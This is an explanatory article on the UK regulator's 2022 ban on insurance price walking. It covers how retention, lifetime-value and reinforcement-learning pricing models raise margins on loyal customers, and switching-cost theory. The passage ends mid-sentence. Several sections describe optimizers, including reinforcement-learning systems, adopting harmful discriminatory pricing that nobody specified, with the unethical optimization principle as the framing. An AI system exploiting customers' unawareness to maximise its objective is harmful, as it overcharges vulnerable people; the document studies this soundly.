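# The UK ban on insurance price walking and what it teaches about harmful strategies found by optimization

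## Insurance pricing and what price walking was

Price walking means raising a customer's price at successive renewals for reasons other than risk or cost. Until 2022 most UK home and motor insurers did this, using statistical models to predict which customers were unlikely to leave. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, studied the practice for two years, banned it from 1 January 2022 and published an evaluation of the ban in July 2025.

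Few households can avoid buying motor or home insurance. The law requires drivers to insure against harm to third parties, and mortgage lenders generally insist on buildings cover. The FCA's interim report, *General insurance pricing practices* (2019), put the home market in 2018 at over 18 million policies and almost £5 billion in premiums, and the motor market at over 27 million policies and just over £13 billion. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) gives 2024 figures of 15 million home policies, 28 million motor policies and £22.4 billion in combined premiums. ("GIPP remedies" is the FCA's name for the package of rules that includes the ban.) The average motor premium was £562 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Association of British Insurers figures reported in *Motor premium prices slip but payouts stay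 at record level in Q3* (Kenning, 2026).

### What goes into a premium

Leaving tax aside, a premium has three parts. The first is the expected claims cost, which is the insurer's estimate of what it will pay out in claims on the policy. For a house, that estimate may depend on whether there is a smoke detector, how many children live there and how old the policyholder is. The second is expenses, which cover running the business, selling the policy and winning the customer. The third is margin, which is whatever remains.

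Firms price walk by changing the margin. If two customers carry the same risk and cost the same to serve, the parts of their premiums that cover risk and service costs are equal, and any difference in price is a difference in margin. Only one firm in the FCA's sample applied a uniform margin to all its business. The others practised some form of margin optimisation, which means setting the margin for each customer or group to meet a business aim such as profit or retention.

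To compare customers with each other, the FCA calculated a figure for every policy that it called the customer margin:

customer margin = (premium − expected claims cost) ÷ premium

A £200 policy with an expected claims cost of £150 has a customer margin of 25%. The insurer's expenses still have to come out of that margin, so a policy can easily have a positive customer margin and lose money. Between 2014 and 2018, the average customer margin was 38% in home insurance and 24% in motor insurance.

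Insurers carry the risk, but another firm often decides the price. In 2017 insurers sold 60% of motor insurance directly, measured by premium, but only 27% of home insurance. Banks and building societies sold another 24% of home insurance, much of it alongside mortgages. When an intermediary sells the policy, the insurer may still set the final price. Alternatively, it may quote the intermediary a "net rated price", which usually covers the risk plus something for expenses and profit, and let the intermediary add its commission and choose what the customer pays. Some insurers let the intermediary set both figures. Price walking can therefore happen at more than one point in the chain, and a rule that bound only insurers would have missed part of it. For this reason, Chan and colleagues measured price walking separately for each combination of underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type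 of cover.

### New customers, renewals and tenure

Home and motor policies normally last a year. A firm quotes people who are not yet customers a "new business price", then sends those who buy a policy a renewal offer a year later. Before the ban, it could calculate the renewal price quite differently. Tenure, the number of years a customer has stayed with the same provider, is longer in home insurance, where renewals brought in about 80% of insurers' premiums, compared with 50% in motor.

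Firms compete hardest over the new business price, in large part because of price comparison websites. These sites list quotes from many firms with the cheapest at the top, so a firm that wants to be seen has to be cheap in the first year. It also has to pay the site for each customer it gains there. The sites in the FCA's sample earned £45 per home policy and £51 per motor policy. According to the 2019 report, the sites accounted for 13% of home policy sales and 31% of motor policy sales. Their share of home policies in the evaluation's sample was much higher, at 35% before the ban and 39% after it, but the two datasets differ too much to treat the gap between them as growth.

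At renewal, customers see no such list unless they look for one. They receive a single quote from their current insurer. Rules from 2017 require the insurer to print last year's premium next to the new one, which helps, but not to explain the difference. Some of the renewal letters the FCA reviewed gave reasons, such as higher costs or a change in tax, but none mentioned the end of an introductory discount.

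Many customers did not need to respond to the letter because their policies had auto-renewal, a term under which a policy renews unless the customer stops it. In the sample, 59% of home policies and 68% of motor policies had it. Auto-renewal can protect drivers who forget to renew from being uninsured and breaking the law. It also suited firms that wanted to keep their customers. Every firm in the sample offered it at the time of purchase, mostly as the default, and most made customers phone to cancel it, even if they had bought online. Some notices prominently stated that customers did not need to do anything if their details had not changed.

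The FCA found that auto-renewal was associated with higher prices in home insurance but not in motor. The home result doesn't show that auto-renewal caused the higher prices, because customers who leave a default alone probably also shop around less and might have paid more anyway. However, a few firms did use auto-renewal in their pricing as a sign of what a customer would put up with, and at least one charged higher margins as a result.

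### One customer over five renewals

Take an invented customer, Joan, who insures her house and then renews five times. Nothing about the house or about Joan's habits changes, and repair costs stay flat, so the expected claims cost is £150 every year. Expenses are £40 every year. (In practice they would be higher in the first year, when the firm pays to acquire her.)

| | Price | Expected claims cost | Customer margin | Left after claims and expenses | Running total |
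|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New business | £175 | £150 | 14% | −£15 | −£15 |
| Renewal 1 | £195 | £150 | 23% | £5 | −£10 |
| Renewal 2 | £215 | £150 | 30% | £25 | £15 |
| Renewal 3 | £230 | £150 | 35% | £40 | £55 |
| Renewal 4 | £240 | £150 | 38% | £50 | £105 |
| Renewal 5 | £250 | £150 | 40% | £60 | £165 |

The firm sells Joan her first policy at a loss. By her fifth renewal she pays £250, while a new customer with an identical house still pays £175 for the same policy. Over the six years, Joan has paid £1,305. Someone who switched firms every year at £175 each time would have paid £1,050, but would have had to spend time filling in forms.

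When the FCA asked why prices rose at renewal, firms mainly said they had to recover what they lost on introductory discounts. In Joan's case, that explains the increases only up to the second renewal, when the running total turns positive. Many real firms also kept raising their margins after recovering the discount.

Joan's figures are made up, but they follow a pattern close to the one the FCA found. Average margins rose at each of the first five renewals, by less each time, and then nearly levelled off. After allowing for other customer characteristics, the FCA estimated that margins on customers of more than ten years were 32 percentage points higher than on new customers in home insurance, and 25 points higher in motor.

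A firm can raise a customer's price without price walking. If a run of storms raised Joan's expected claims cost to £200, for example, the firm could charge her £50 more for that reason. The useful comparison is with what the same firm would charge her for the same policy, through the same sales channel, if she were a new customer. This is the equivalent new business price (ENBP), and the ban makes it the ceiling for renewal offers.

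The FCA found no evidence that insurers' profits were excessive overall. Home insurers made about £8 per policy from the core product and motor insurers about £2, and most of their profit came from add-ons, instalment plans and investment income. Much of the extra money that long-standing customers like Joan paid went on other people's discounts and on the advertising and commission that brought those people in. The FCA put the cost of attracting new business at £2.3 billion a year, and many firms offset losses on new customers with higher margins on old ones. An insurer that stopped price walking on its own would have had to raise its prices for new customers, and would have ranked lower on comparison sites.

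### The regulator and the course of the case

The FCA took over the regulation of financial firms' conduct from the Financial Services Authority in April 2013. It is an independent public body that answers to the Treasury and Parliament, and it is funded entirely by fees from the roughly 42,000 firms it regulates. It authorises firms, supervises them, writes rules for them and can punish them, in some cases through the criminal courts. It also runs market studies, such as its investigation of price walking, to look for harm across a whole market even if no firm has broken a rule.

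Nobody can see price walking in a single customer's bill, so the FCA's powers to demand information from firms matter a good deal. These powers are in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2022), a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Under section 165, the FCA can send an authorised firm a written notice requiring specified information or documents by a reasonable deadline, provided it reasonably needs them for its functions. It can also specify the form of the information and require the firm to have it verified. The section also covers other companies in the firm's group and anyone who provides a service to an insurer, which on its wording would include a supplier of pricing software. Section 166 lets the FCA require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the FCA appoints or approves, and the firm must give that expert all reasonable help.

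The case began in October 2018 with the FCA's *Pricing practices in the retail general insurance sector*, a review of household insurers. It reported that some identifiable groups paid significantly more than others with similar risk and similar costs, and that firms' pricing controls were too weak to show reliably that they were treating customers fairly. The FCA opened a market study of home and motor insurance the same month. In its interim report of October 2019, it estimated that 6 million policyholders had paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. In the final report of September 2020, it proposed that renewing customers should pay no more than new ones. The FCA published the final rules in May 2021, in *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021), and the pricing rule took effect on 1 January 2022. In July 2025 the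 evaluation by Chan and colleagues concluded that the rules had reduced price walking.

### Harm that an optimizer finds

An optimizer is any procedure that searches through possible actions for the ones that score best on some measure. Optimization-discovered harm is a harmful strategy that nobody specified but that an optimizer adopts because it scores well on the objective. Price walking looks like a natural example. If an insurer gives a program records of which customers left after which price increases, and has it find the renewal prices that earn the most over the years a customer is likely to stay, the program will raise prices for the people who do not leave. Nobody has to write a rule about loyal customers, because the program can find from the records that charging them more is profitable.

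Regulators have begun to prepare for systems with much more freedom than a pricing model. In November 2026 the FCA set out what it expects of firms that use AI agents, software that takes actions on its own. Its expectations include clear accountability and a plan for when things go wrong (Simms, 2026, *FCA warns on danger of agentic AI blurring boundaries*). The Mills Review of AI in retail finance, which the FCA published the same year, proposes that the regulator build AI agents into its own supervision. Price walking is a finished case, with a measured harm, a ban and an evaluation. The question for regulators is what it teaches them about systems that find such strategies themselves.

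How much the insurers' models discovered is debatable. Firms told the FCA that they set prices by how likely a customer was to renew and how profitable that customer would be over time, so they had chosen the objective and could describe the strategy. They may not have needed a model at all for customers on old products no longer on sale. Insurers often knew very little about these customers, and the FCA noted that a firm might simply apply a common increase every year. Other evidence is closer to discovery by the models. A few firms reviewed the factors in their pricing models and changed or dropped some that had turned out to correlate, unintentionally, with signs that a customer was vulnerable.

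## How pricing models arrive at higher prices for loyal customers

Most firms in the FCA's sample priced a policy in two stages, using different models for each. Deloitte's *Con-19-052 trends in general insurance pricing* (2019), a study for the FCA, calls these stages technical pricing and retail pricing. Technical pricing covers the risk that a customer brings to the insurer. Price walking happens in retail pricing, where the firm decides how much to add on top, based partly on how likely the customer is to renew and how much they are willing to pay.

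### The models behind a price

The risk model turns facts about the customer and the property or car into an expected claims cost. The firm then runs several models that predict what the customer will do.

A conversion model estimates what share of quotes to new customers will become sales, and how that share changes with the price. A retention model does the same for renewal offers. Ancillary product models predict income from add-ons, such as legal expenses cover, and from premium finance, the charge for paying in monthly instalments. Motor insurers earned between £3 and £110 per policy on premium finance. Firms also told the FCA that they were likely to charge less for the core policy if they expected the customer to buy an add-on.

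A lifetime value model combines these predictions. It adds up the income the firm expects from the core policy, including possible renewals and add-ons, deducts the costs and converts the total into today's money. Firms used the result to set prices and to decide how much to spend on marketing and how much they could afford to lose on new business in total. Firms' models used longer expected stays for home customers than for motor customers, so a motor insurer had less time to reach its profit target.

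Firms' pricing models used anywhere from under 50 to over 400 factors. Firms used some of these, such as whether a house has a smoke detector, both to predict claims and to set the margin. Other factors had a weaker connection to risk, or no obvious one, including the customer's occupation, where they shop, what else they buy, their credit search history, the browser they used, and the time of day and month in which they bought the policy. A customer's browser has no obvious effect on their chance of making a claim, but it may well correlate with how much they shop around. Firms also gathered more data on customers the longer they stayed, and could use it to raise or lower the renewal price.

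To estimate how customers respond to price, a firm needs to have charged similar people different prices. Its ordinary records are a poor source for this. If it has always charged more to people who seemed unlikely to leave, for example, the records will show high prices alongside high renewal rates, and a model fitted to them may wrongly estimate that price has little effect on renewals. Firms dealt with this partly by running live price tests, in which they made small changes to their prices and tracked sales and renewals. The FCA found that they ran these tests continuously.

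*Reinforcement Learning applied to Insurance Portfolio Pursuit* (Young, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example of such a system for comparison websites. The researchers, several of whom work for the consultancy Accenture, built it to mimic standard industry methods. One model predicts rivals' quotes from past quotes that insurers buy from the websites. Another predicts the chance of a sale at each price, given those rival quotes. An optimiser then searches for the price with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of a sale multiplied by the profit from that sale. For 12% of customers, the system also randomly raises or lowers the price by 3%, 5% or 7% to produce fresh data for the next round of fitting.

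At some firms, staff could offer a discount to customers who phoned to complain. The system calculated the discount from the renewal premium, the number of products the customer held and the customer's lifetime value. Other firms had a policy of making a single offer with little or no room to negotiate. None of the renewal documents that the FCA reviewed mentioned that customers could negotiate, so those who didn't think to ask paid the price in their renewal letter.

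### Shoppers and stayers

Firms optimised for different things, including profit, retention, sales and customer numbers. Profit is the simplest case. Let m be the margin in pounds, meaning the price minus the expected claims cost, and let r(m) be the chance that the customer renews at that margin. Ignoring other costs, the insurer chooses m to maximise:

expected profit = m × r(m)

A higher margin earns more from each customer who renews, but fewer customers renew. The most profitable margin depends on how quickly the renewal rate r(m) falls as the margin m rises.

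Two hypothetical groups of customers, shoppers and stayers, have identical houses and identical risks. If the insurer charges a margin of £m, shoppers renew with probability 0.90 − 0.006m and stayers with probability 0.96 − 0.002m. The groups renew at similar rates when the margin is zero, but each extra £10 leads six more in every hundred shoppers to leave and only two more in every hundred stayers.

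For shoppers, the most profitable margin is £75, which gives a 45% chance of renewal and an expected profit of £33.75. For stayers it is £240, which gives a 48% chance and £115.20. The table compares these margins with other ways of pricing the same customers, assuming equal numbers in each group.

| Pricing rule | Shoppers' margin | Stayers' margin | Shoppers who renew | Stayers who renew | Average profit per customer |
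|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best margin for each group | £75 | £240 | 45% | 48% | £74.48 |
| Best single margin that keeps some of both | £116.25 | £116.25 | 20% | 73% | £54.06 |
| Stayers' best margin for everyone | £240 | £240 | 0% | 48% | £57.60 |
| Best margin for each group, with a £100 cap | £75 | £100 | 45% | 76% | £54.88 |

If an insurer must set the same margin for everyone and wants to keep some customers from both groups, its best margin is £116.25, which earns about £54 per customer. With these numbers, it could earn slightly more by setting the margin at £240 and losing all the shoppers, none of whom would renew at a margin of £150 or more. Setting a different margin for each group earns more than either option, about £74 per customer.

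The calculation has no term for loyalty. The optimiser charges stayers more because their chance of renewing falls more slowly as the price rises. The result would also be hard to spot from renewal rates, because shoppers and stayers renew at almost the same rate once the insurer charges each group its most profitable margin. A manager who checked only retention would think both groups were equally satisfied.

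The curves also leave out why people stay. The FCA said customers might not react to a higher price because they find switching a nuisance, prefer the brand, or don't know the offer is uncompetitive. It regarded these reasons quite differently. Someone who knowingly chooses to pay £30 extra for a trusted name may still switch to a rival for a big enough discount. Someone who wrongly believes they already have a good deal won't look at rivals' offers, so rivals have less reason to make them. A retention model records only the price and whether the customer renewed. If both customers renew at the same rate at every price, the model assigns them the same curve and the optimiser sets the same margin for both.

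Tenure predicts price sensitivity in this example because shoppers leave at a higher rate than stayers. Suppose an insurer cannot tell the two groups apart, starts with 100 of each and charges everyone a margin of £116.25 at the first renewal. About 20 shoppers and 73 stayers remain, so the proportion of stayers rises from half to 78%. A retention model that includes tenure will then show that longer-standing customers react less to price, and the optimiser will charge them more. This would happen even if no individual ever became more loyal.

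Real insurers would not want to lose more than half of their customers every year, as the firm in the example does, because a customer who leaves also takes future profits with them. A lifetime value model accounts for this by maximising r(m) × (m + V) instead, where V is the profit the insurer expects from later renewals. For an insurer that plans for exactly two renewals, the best margins for stayers are about £182 at the first and £240 at the second. For shoppers they are £58 and £75. Prices now rise with tenure in both groups, although nobody's habits have changed, because the insurer has less future profit to protect at the second renewal. This effect occurs because the planning period ends. An insurer that always looked the same number of years ahead would charge a given group the same margin every year, so a price walk over ten renewals needs another explanation, such as the changing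 mix of customers.

### Why new customers pay less than cost

Renewal profits give insurers a reason to compete for new customers. In the example with one renewal, a new customer brings in about £74 of expected profit a year later. Ignoring other costs, an insurer could therefore lose up to £74 on the first policy and still break even. If the expected claims cost is £150, it could quote as little as £76.

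Competition pushes it towards that figure. An insurer that quotes £100 loses £50 in the first year but still expects to make about £24 over the two years, so a rival can quote £95, appear above it on a comparison website and still make money. The undercutting can continue until the first-year loss equals the expected profit from the renewal. An insurer that refuses to charge the groups different margins earns at most £57.60 from the renewal, so it cannot quote less than about £92 and would rank below an equally efficient competitor that price walks. With two renewals instead of one, an insurer can recover a first-year loss of up to about £114.

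Deloitte identified two pressures on new business prices besides comparison websites. Customers saw the products as interchangeable, and investment returns were low. Deloitte expected longstanding customers to keep subsidising new ones, even as newer kinds of insurance business appeared, unless regulators or Parliament acted.

If competition hands all of the renewal profit to new customers as discounts, everyone receives a discount first and pays for it later through higher renewal prices. Whether this works out evenly depends on whether insurers can tell stayers from shoppers when they ask for a quote. If insurers could, they would offer a stayer up to £115 off and a shopper only £34, and each would repay roughly what they had received. If they cannot, both receive £74, and the average shopper gains about £41 at the expense of the average stayer.

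The FCA similarly said it would worry less if firms could identify customers with low awareness at the start and give them much lower new business prices. Firms told the regulator that they competed hardest for the customers they expected to be most profitable. But the FCA's initial analysis found little evidence that firms earned different margins on less aware customers than on other similar customers when they were new. An insurer learns a lot about its customers from how they behave at renewal, and its rivals cannot see most of that information.

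### What a margin cap changes

Most firms in the sample limited how far an individual customer's price could rise above cost, for example by capping the margin or the intermediary's commission. These limits were also their main response to concerns about customers who renewed year after year.

Suppose the insurer in the example caps its margin at £100. The cap doesn't affect shoppers, because the most profitable margin on their policies is only £75. Stayers pay a margin of £100 instead of £240, and the lower price raises their renewal rate from 48% to 76%. Expected profit from a stayer falls from £115.20 to £76. As a result, the most the insurer can lose on a first policy and still recover at renewal falls from about £74 to £55. Part of the benefit to stayers therefore comes from smaller discounts for new customers.

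A cap narrows the range of prices available to the optimiser without changing what it maximises, and in the example every stayer ends up exactly at the limit. How much a cap protects people therefore depends almost entirely on where the firm sets it. Some firms with many existing customers were reducing margins to within their new caps, but they had usually chosen to do so over several renewals to avoid sudden price changes. Their agreements with other firms in the supply chain could also limit how quickly they moved.

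Most firms had added constraints for customers who might be vulnerable. Some stopped optimising prices for people over a certain age. Others compared loss ratios (the share of premiums paid out in claims) between vulnerable customers and everyone else. A few methods capped the age or tenure that entered the model. With a tenure cap of five years, for instance, the model would treat someone who had been a customer for twenty years as if they had been one for five. That removes one signal, but in a model with hundreds of factors, others probably carry some of the same information, such as whether the policy auto-renews.

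### Reinforcement learning for the same task

The systems described so far predict how customers will respond and then search for the best price. In reinforcement learning, a program instead takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Researchers have applied it to insurance pricing since at least 2019.

Krasheninnikova, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning for pricing strategy optimization in the insurance industry*, studied how to set renewal prices. They modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a series of decisions in which each action brings a reward and affects the situation the decision-maker faces next. Each action was a change in the renewal price. They tried two objectives: maximising revenue alone, and maximising revenue while keeping customer retention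 above a fixed floor. Their algorithm was "model-free", meaning that it learned which price changes worked well without first building an explicit model of customer behaviour. They tested it on real data from the insurance division of BBVA, a large Spanish bank.

A retention floor does little to protect the customers who pay the most. Suppose the insurer with shoppers and stayers wants to raise its overall renewal rate from 46.5% to 60%. The most profitable way is to cut both margins by £33.75, to £41.25 for shoppers and £206.25 for stayers, which leaves the gap between them at £165. Three quarters of the extra customers who renew are shoppers, because they respond more to a lower price.

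BBVA AI Factory's *Adding fairness to dynamic pricing with Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with several kinds of simulated customer. Some almost never accepted an offer above a certain price, others barely reacted to price, and one group was more likely to buy at higher prices, as buyers of luxury goods may be. The team had to add a measure of fairness as a separate goal, because the goal of maximising revenue did not include one.

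Selling to new customers is a harder problem for a learning program. Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues note in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that customers may accept fewer than 2% of an insurer's quotes. A program that learned only from sales would get zero reward about 49 times out of 50. It would also have to set each quote without access to rivals' prices, and a pricing rule that worked one month might be out of date within weeks. Two of the researchers work for the UK insurer esure, which supplied the commercial data the team used to model its synthetic market.

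Their solution was to estimate a conversion model from past data and use it to calculate the reward:

reward = estimated chance of a sale × (price − expected claims cost)

The program now received a useful signal from every quote, including those that customers would have turned down. It could multiply a benchmark premium by anything from 0.7 to 1.3, and it learned offline from a simulator built from five million synthetic quotes. In tests on customers who were not in its training data, it earned more than a standard reinforcement learning program, one that set prices at random, and three conventional optimisers that had to estimate the market's prices. Only a program with perfect information about the market did better. The random program lost money quickly, which is one reason an insurer would hesitate to let a program learn by trial and error on real customers.

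This reward counts only first-year profit. Treetanthiploet's team chose it because estimates of later profits are less certain. As a side effect, any sale below the expected claims cost earns a negative reward, so the program gains nothing by selling at a loss. If an insurer added the expected profit from renewals to the term in brackets, quoting below cost could again become the best option, for the same reason as in the shopper and stayer example.

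Young and colleagues arrive at a formula of this kind by another route. Their program tries to build up a target mix of customers, for instance by age, location and occupation. It chooses the price that maximises:

chance of a sale × (a − k)

Here a is the price divided by the expected cost. The number k equals 1 for a customer who makes no difference to the target mix, and is below 1 for a customer the firm particularly wants. A valuable customer is therefore priced like one who costs less to insure, and gets a lower quote. In the experiments, the price could not fall below the expected cost, but only because a was restricted to values between 1 and 2.

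More recent work removes the prediction step. In *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026) address a weakness of "predict-then-optimize", which means fitting a demand model and then searching it for the best price. If the demand model is wrong, perhaps because past pricing distorted the data, the optimiser will choose poor prices and overestimate the revenue from them. They suggest that an insurer first charge randomised prices for a while and record the probability of each one. The insurer can then use the same data to estimate how any new pricing rule would have performed.

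The basic method finds the past customers who happened to receive the price that the new rule would have chosen. It divides the profit from each of them by the probability of that price, counts every other customer as zero, and averages the results over all customers to get the estimate. If the insurer had chosen at random between five equally likely prices, about a fifth of the customers would match the new rule, and each of them would count five times. This weighting makes the estimate correct on average but quite noisy, so Günther's team reduced the noise by also using customers who had received nearby prices.

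The insurer can now test any number of rules without running another experiment. It can also train a neural network to choose prices directly, adjusting it to maximize estimated profit. In a simulated market for travel insurance, neural networks could earn more than the predict-then-optimize method, though their results varied more between simulations. There is also a simpler version that produces readable weights for each customer characteristic.

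An analyst inspecting a retention model can plot the renewal curve for each group of customers and see which groups the firm expects to accept a higher price. A network trained directly on profit may set higher prices for the same people without producing a renewal curve. To find out whether it does, the analyst would have to enter pairs of customers with the same risk and compare their prices.

### What insurers are known to use

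The evidence is strongest for the conventional methods. Most firms that gave information to the FCA used conversion, retention and ancillary product models together with lifetime value models, and most used some form of cap. A few insurers and intermediaries simply charged every customer in a group the same margin.

Much less is public about the statistical techniques inside these models. In *Machine Learning*, a talk to actuaries, Wilson and Kuganesan (2018) of the accountancy firm EY used a retention model, which predicts the chance of renewal at each price, as their running example. They imagined an analyst who finds that gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, beats the firm's existing model, and then has to get it approved and into live use. This suggests that retention models were routine by then and that firms were at least considering machine learning for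 them. Five years later, Treetanthiploet and colleagues still described the industry standard as models trained on historic data that feed an optimiser.

There is plenty of interest in using reinforcement learning for pricing, but little sign that UK insurers use it on live customers. The 2019 renewal paper used real data, but that does not mean that BBVA charged customers the resulting prices. The esure work used a synthetic market. The insurer's name is also on a webinar about reinforcement learning for price optimisation, part of Women in Data's *Lunch and Learn Webinar Series*. The Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of firms were using AI, but that figure covers every purpose and the whole financial sector, so it does not show whether insurers use reinforcement learning to set prices.

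The clearest example of a live system that updates itself comes from the Australian insurer NRMA. Ambiata's *Case Study* reports that NRMA used "closed-loop" machine learning, in which the results of earlier decisions feed into later ones, to personalise quotes for new motor customers, and that the share of quotes that turned into sales rose by more than 10%. Ambiata was a supplier describing its own project. The study covers new business, so it gives no evidence about how NRMA priced renewals.

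Online retailers went further, and did so earlier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes field experiments, begun in July 2018, in which a system set real prices for thousands of products on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Its developers first trained it on past decisions by human specialists and pricing rules, because learning from scratch would have lost money. It could then use daily data on each product's price, sales and customer traffic. An insurer with annual policies, by contrast, finds out only once a year whether a given customer will accept a higher renewal price.

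## What the models found and what the firms chose

The claim that optimisers discovered price walking could mean that nobody at the insurers planned to charge loyal customers more until a model showed it was profitable. It could also make the weaker point that people made the plan and used models to calculate whom to charge and how much. There is good evidence that insurers used models this way, but very little that the plan itself came from a model.

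### A strategy the firms could describe

Most firms in the FCA's 2019 sample used price walking as a strategy, knowingly priced on likelihood to renew, and had target margins. The firms set these targets, and their pricing models often determined how many renewals it would take a customer to reach them.

The best evidence that price walking needed no optimiser comes from products no longer on sale. Firms may have applied a uniform yearly increase to these, which a spreadsheet can do. A few firms had begun to undo the results with equally simple decisions, such as moving customers onto current products or offering them new business prices on their old terms.

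Some firms opted out of price walking from the start, although doing so was costly. Certain niche insurers charged a flat margin and gave new customers no discount. At least two firms had tested or launched products that limited renewal increases. One promised a renewal price at least as competitive as the equivalent new business price, and another fixed the price for three years.

Firms charged different prices even to customers who had stayed equally long, based on what each seemed willing to accept. Those differences came from the models, since the same yearly increase for everyone could not produce them and nobody could have specified them all by hand. Just 20 yes-or-no facts about a customer give more than a million combinations, and some firms' models used over 400 factors.

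The strongest evidence of discovery is that some pricing factors turned out to track vulnerability. A few firms later changed or dropped them. The signs of vulnerability that firms looked for included the customer's age and whether they had switched or negotiated in recent years. A retention model will also predict that someone who never switches or negotiates will renew at a higher price. A firm could therefore use its model only to identify likely renewers and still select many vulnerable people without anyone intending it.

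### What switching costs predict

Economists had explained low first prices and high later ones long before insurers used machine learning. A switching cost is whatever a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the time it takes to fill in forms. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, showed that prices start low in a market with switching costs because firms compete for customers who will be valuable later.

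Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give a simple model in which two identical firms compete for one customer, who buys once in each of two periods. Supplying the product costs a firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching supplier costs the customer s, and neither firm can commit to a future price.

The way to solve it is to start at the end. In the second period the rival would be willing to sell at cost, so the firm that already has the customer can charge just under c₂ + s and keep them. That makes the customer worth s in future profit. Competition turns that profit into a discount on the first price, as it did with the shoppers and stayers:

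first price = c₁ − s

later price = c₂ + s

Suppose a home policy costs £190 a year to provide, as Joan's did. The FCA's survey put the average cost of searching and switching at £38 for home insurance (and £42 for motor). The model gives a first-year price of £152 and a renewal price of £228, which add up to £380, or two years' costs. The firms in this model have no data on the customer and make no individual predictions. The prices are the same whether or not the customer expects the increase, because the firms expect it and compete away the renewal profit by lowering the first-year price.

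Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, adds that the pattern is clearest when firms can tell new customers from existing ones and charge them different prices. Insurers can do this easily because they send renewal letters only to people they already cover. He lists car insurance among the industries where switching costs seem to matter.

The theory also explains how customers can lose while insurers make little money. Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms may spend their expected future profits on advertising and marketing rather than on better deals for new customers. This leaves customers worse off without making the firms better off, which fits the modest profits and heavy acquisition costs that the FCA found.

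It does less well on the walking. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market that runs for many periods, which new firms can freely enter. If φ is the chance that a customer is still in the market next period, and δ is what £1 next period is worth today, the prices are:

new customers pay c − φδs

existing customers pay c + (1 − φδ)s

With the same £190 and £38, a φ of 0.9 and no discounting of the future, new customers pay about £156 and existing customers about £194. The difference is £38 however long existing customers stay. The model therefore predicts a single increase at the first renewal, whereas real margins rose at each of the first five renewals.

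The real gap was also too big for a £38 switching cost to explain. A customer with an expected claims cost of £150 and a first-year margin of 14% pays about £174. The FCA estimated that margins were 32 percentage points higher for home customers of more than ten years, which would raise the price to about £278, or roughly £100 more. People who stay that long presumably dislike switching more than most, which could account for some of the gap. However, when the FCA compared individual customers, it found no evidence that those with higher switching costs paid higher margins. It cautioned that switching costs are hard to estimate and that firms do not track them directly.

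Other survey answers suggest that some people knowingly paid more to avoid hassle. Home insurance customers who knew they could get a better deal but did not think the saving was worth the effort paid a median margin 14 points higher than customers who believed they already had one of the lowest prices. In motor insurance, the difference was 5 points.

The FCA nevertheless concluded that firms were discriminating primarily by awareness, meaning how much customers understood about insurance pricing and how competitive their own deal was. Its survey classed 55% of home customers as possibly unaware, and they paid margins 6 points higher than the rest. For motor customers the difference was only 1 point, so "primarily" seems too strong, at least for motor. But if the FCA was right, the models could have led firms to discriminate by awareness without knowing it. The firms used the models to look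 for customers who were likely to renew, and many of those customers did not know they were overpaying.

It is hard to tell from prices alone whether an optimiser discovered price walking. Switching-cost theory predicts that a manager who thinks two years ahead will offer a low first price and a high renewal price, and so will an optimiser that maximises customer lifetime value. A firm that copies its rivals will do the same.

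### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) argue mathematically in *An unethical optimization principle* that optimisers will often find strategies of this kind. They claim that an AI seeking the highest risk-adjusted return (the return after allowing for the risk taken to earn it) is "disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy" unless its objective takes enough account of that danger.

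*An Unethical Optimization Principle* opens with the example of an AI that sets a price for each insurance customer and finds it profitable to exploit people's psychology or their unwillingness to shop around. It also cites a 2018 newspaper report that several motor insurers quoted appreciably more for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for a John Smith with identical details. An earlier version of the paper came out in 2019, a month after the FCA's interim report, and thanks Andrew Bailey, then the FCA's chief executive, for helpful discussions. Neither version analyses any insurer's data, so the example illustrates the principle but is not evidence that insurers' models behaved this way.

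The argument starts with a program that looks through a large set of strategies and picks the one with the highest apparent return, A. Some strategies carry an expected penalty, C, such as fines, compensation or a boycott, which the program does not know about. The true return, T, is:

T = A − C + Q

Here Q covers all the other errors in the program's forecast. A strategy counts as unethical if C is above zero. Let η be the proportion of available strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the program picks one. The unethical odds ratio, Υ, compares the program's odds of picking an unethical strategy with the odds from choosing at random:

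Υ = [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [η ÷ (1 − η)]

If one strategy in twenty is unethical and Υ is 10, the program picks an unethical one about 35% of the time.

Υ is greater than 1 because Beale and colleagues assume that, forecasting errors aside, ethical and unethical strategies are equally good once the penalties have been paid. If a program ignores those penalties, the unethical strategies appear more profitable. Suppose two pricing rules are each worth £1 million, but one would have earned £1.2 million without an expected penalty of £200,000. The program compares £1.2 million with £1 million and picks the rule with the penalty. Across all strategies, the average apparent return is higher by Δ among the unethical ones. Because penalties vary, their returns are also more spread out, by a factor of 1 + γ.

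A small average advantage becomes a large one at the top of the ranking. Suppose returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and unethical strategies return half a standard deviation more on average. An unethical strategy is then 2.9 times as likely as an ethical one to return more than two standard deviations above the ethical average, 4.6 times as likely to exceed three, and 7.3 times as likely to exceed four. The more strategies the program searches, the higher the winner's return tends to be, and the more likely the winner is to be unethical. As the number of strategies grows without limit, p tends to 1, however small η is.

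This changes if returns are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme results are much more common than on a bell curve. For one standard family of such distributions, in which a lower value of ν means a fatter tail, the odds ratio settles at a finite value:

Υ → (1 + γ)^ν

With ν at 7, a spread 5% wider gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, and a spread 50% wider gives about 17.

The 2019 version includes a simulation with 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. These are the percentages of runs in which the best-scoring strategy was unethical:

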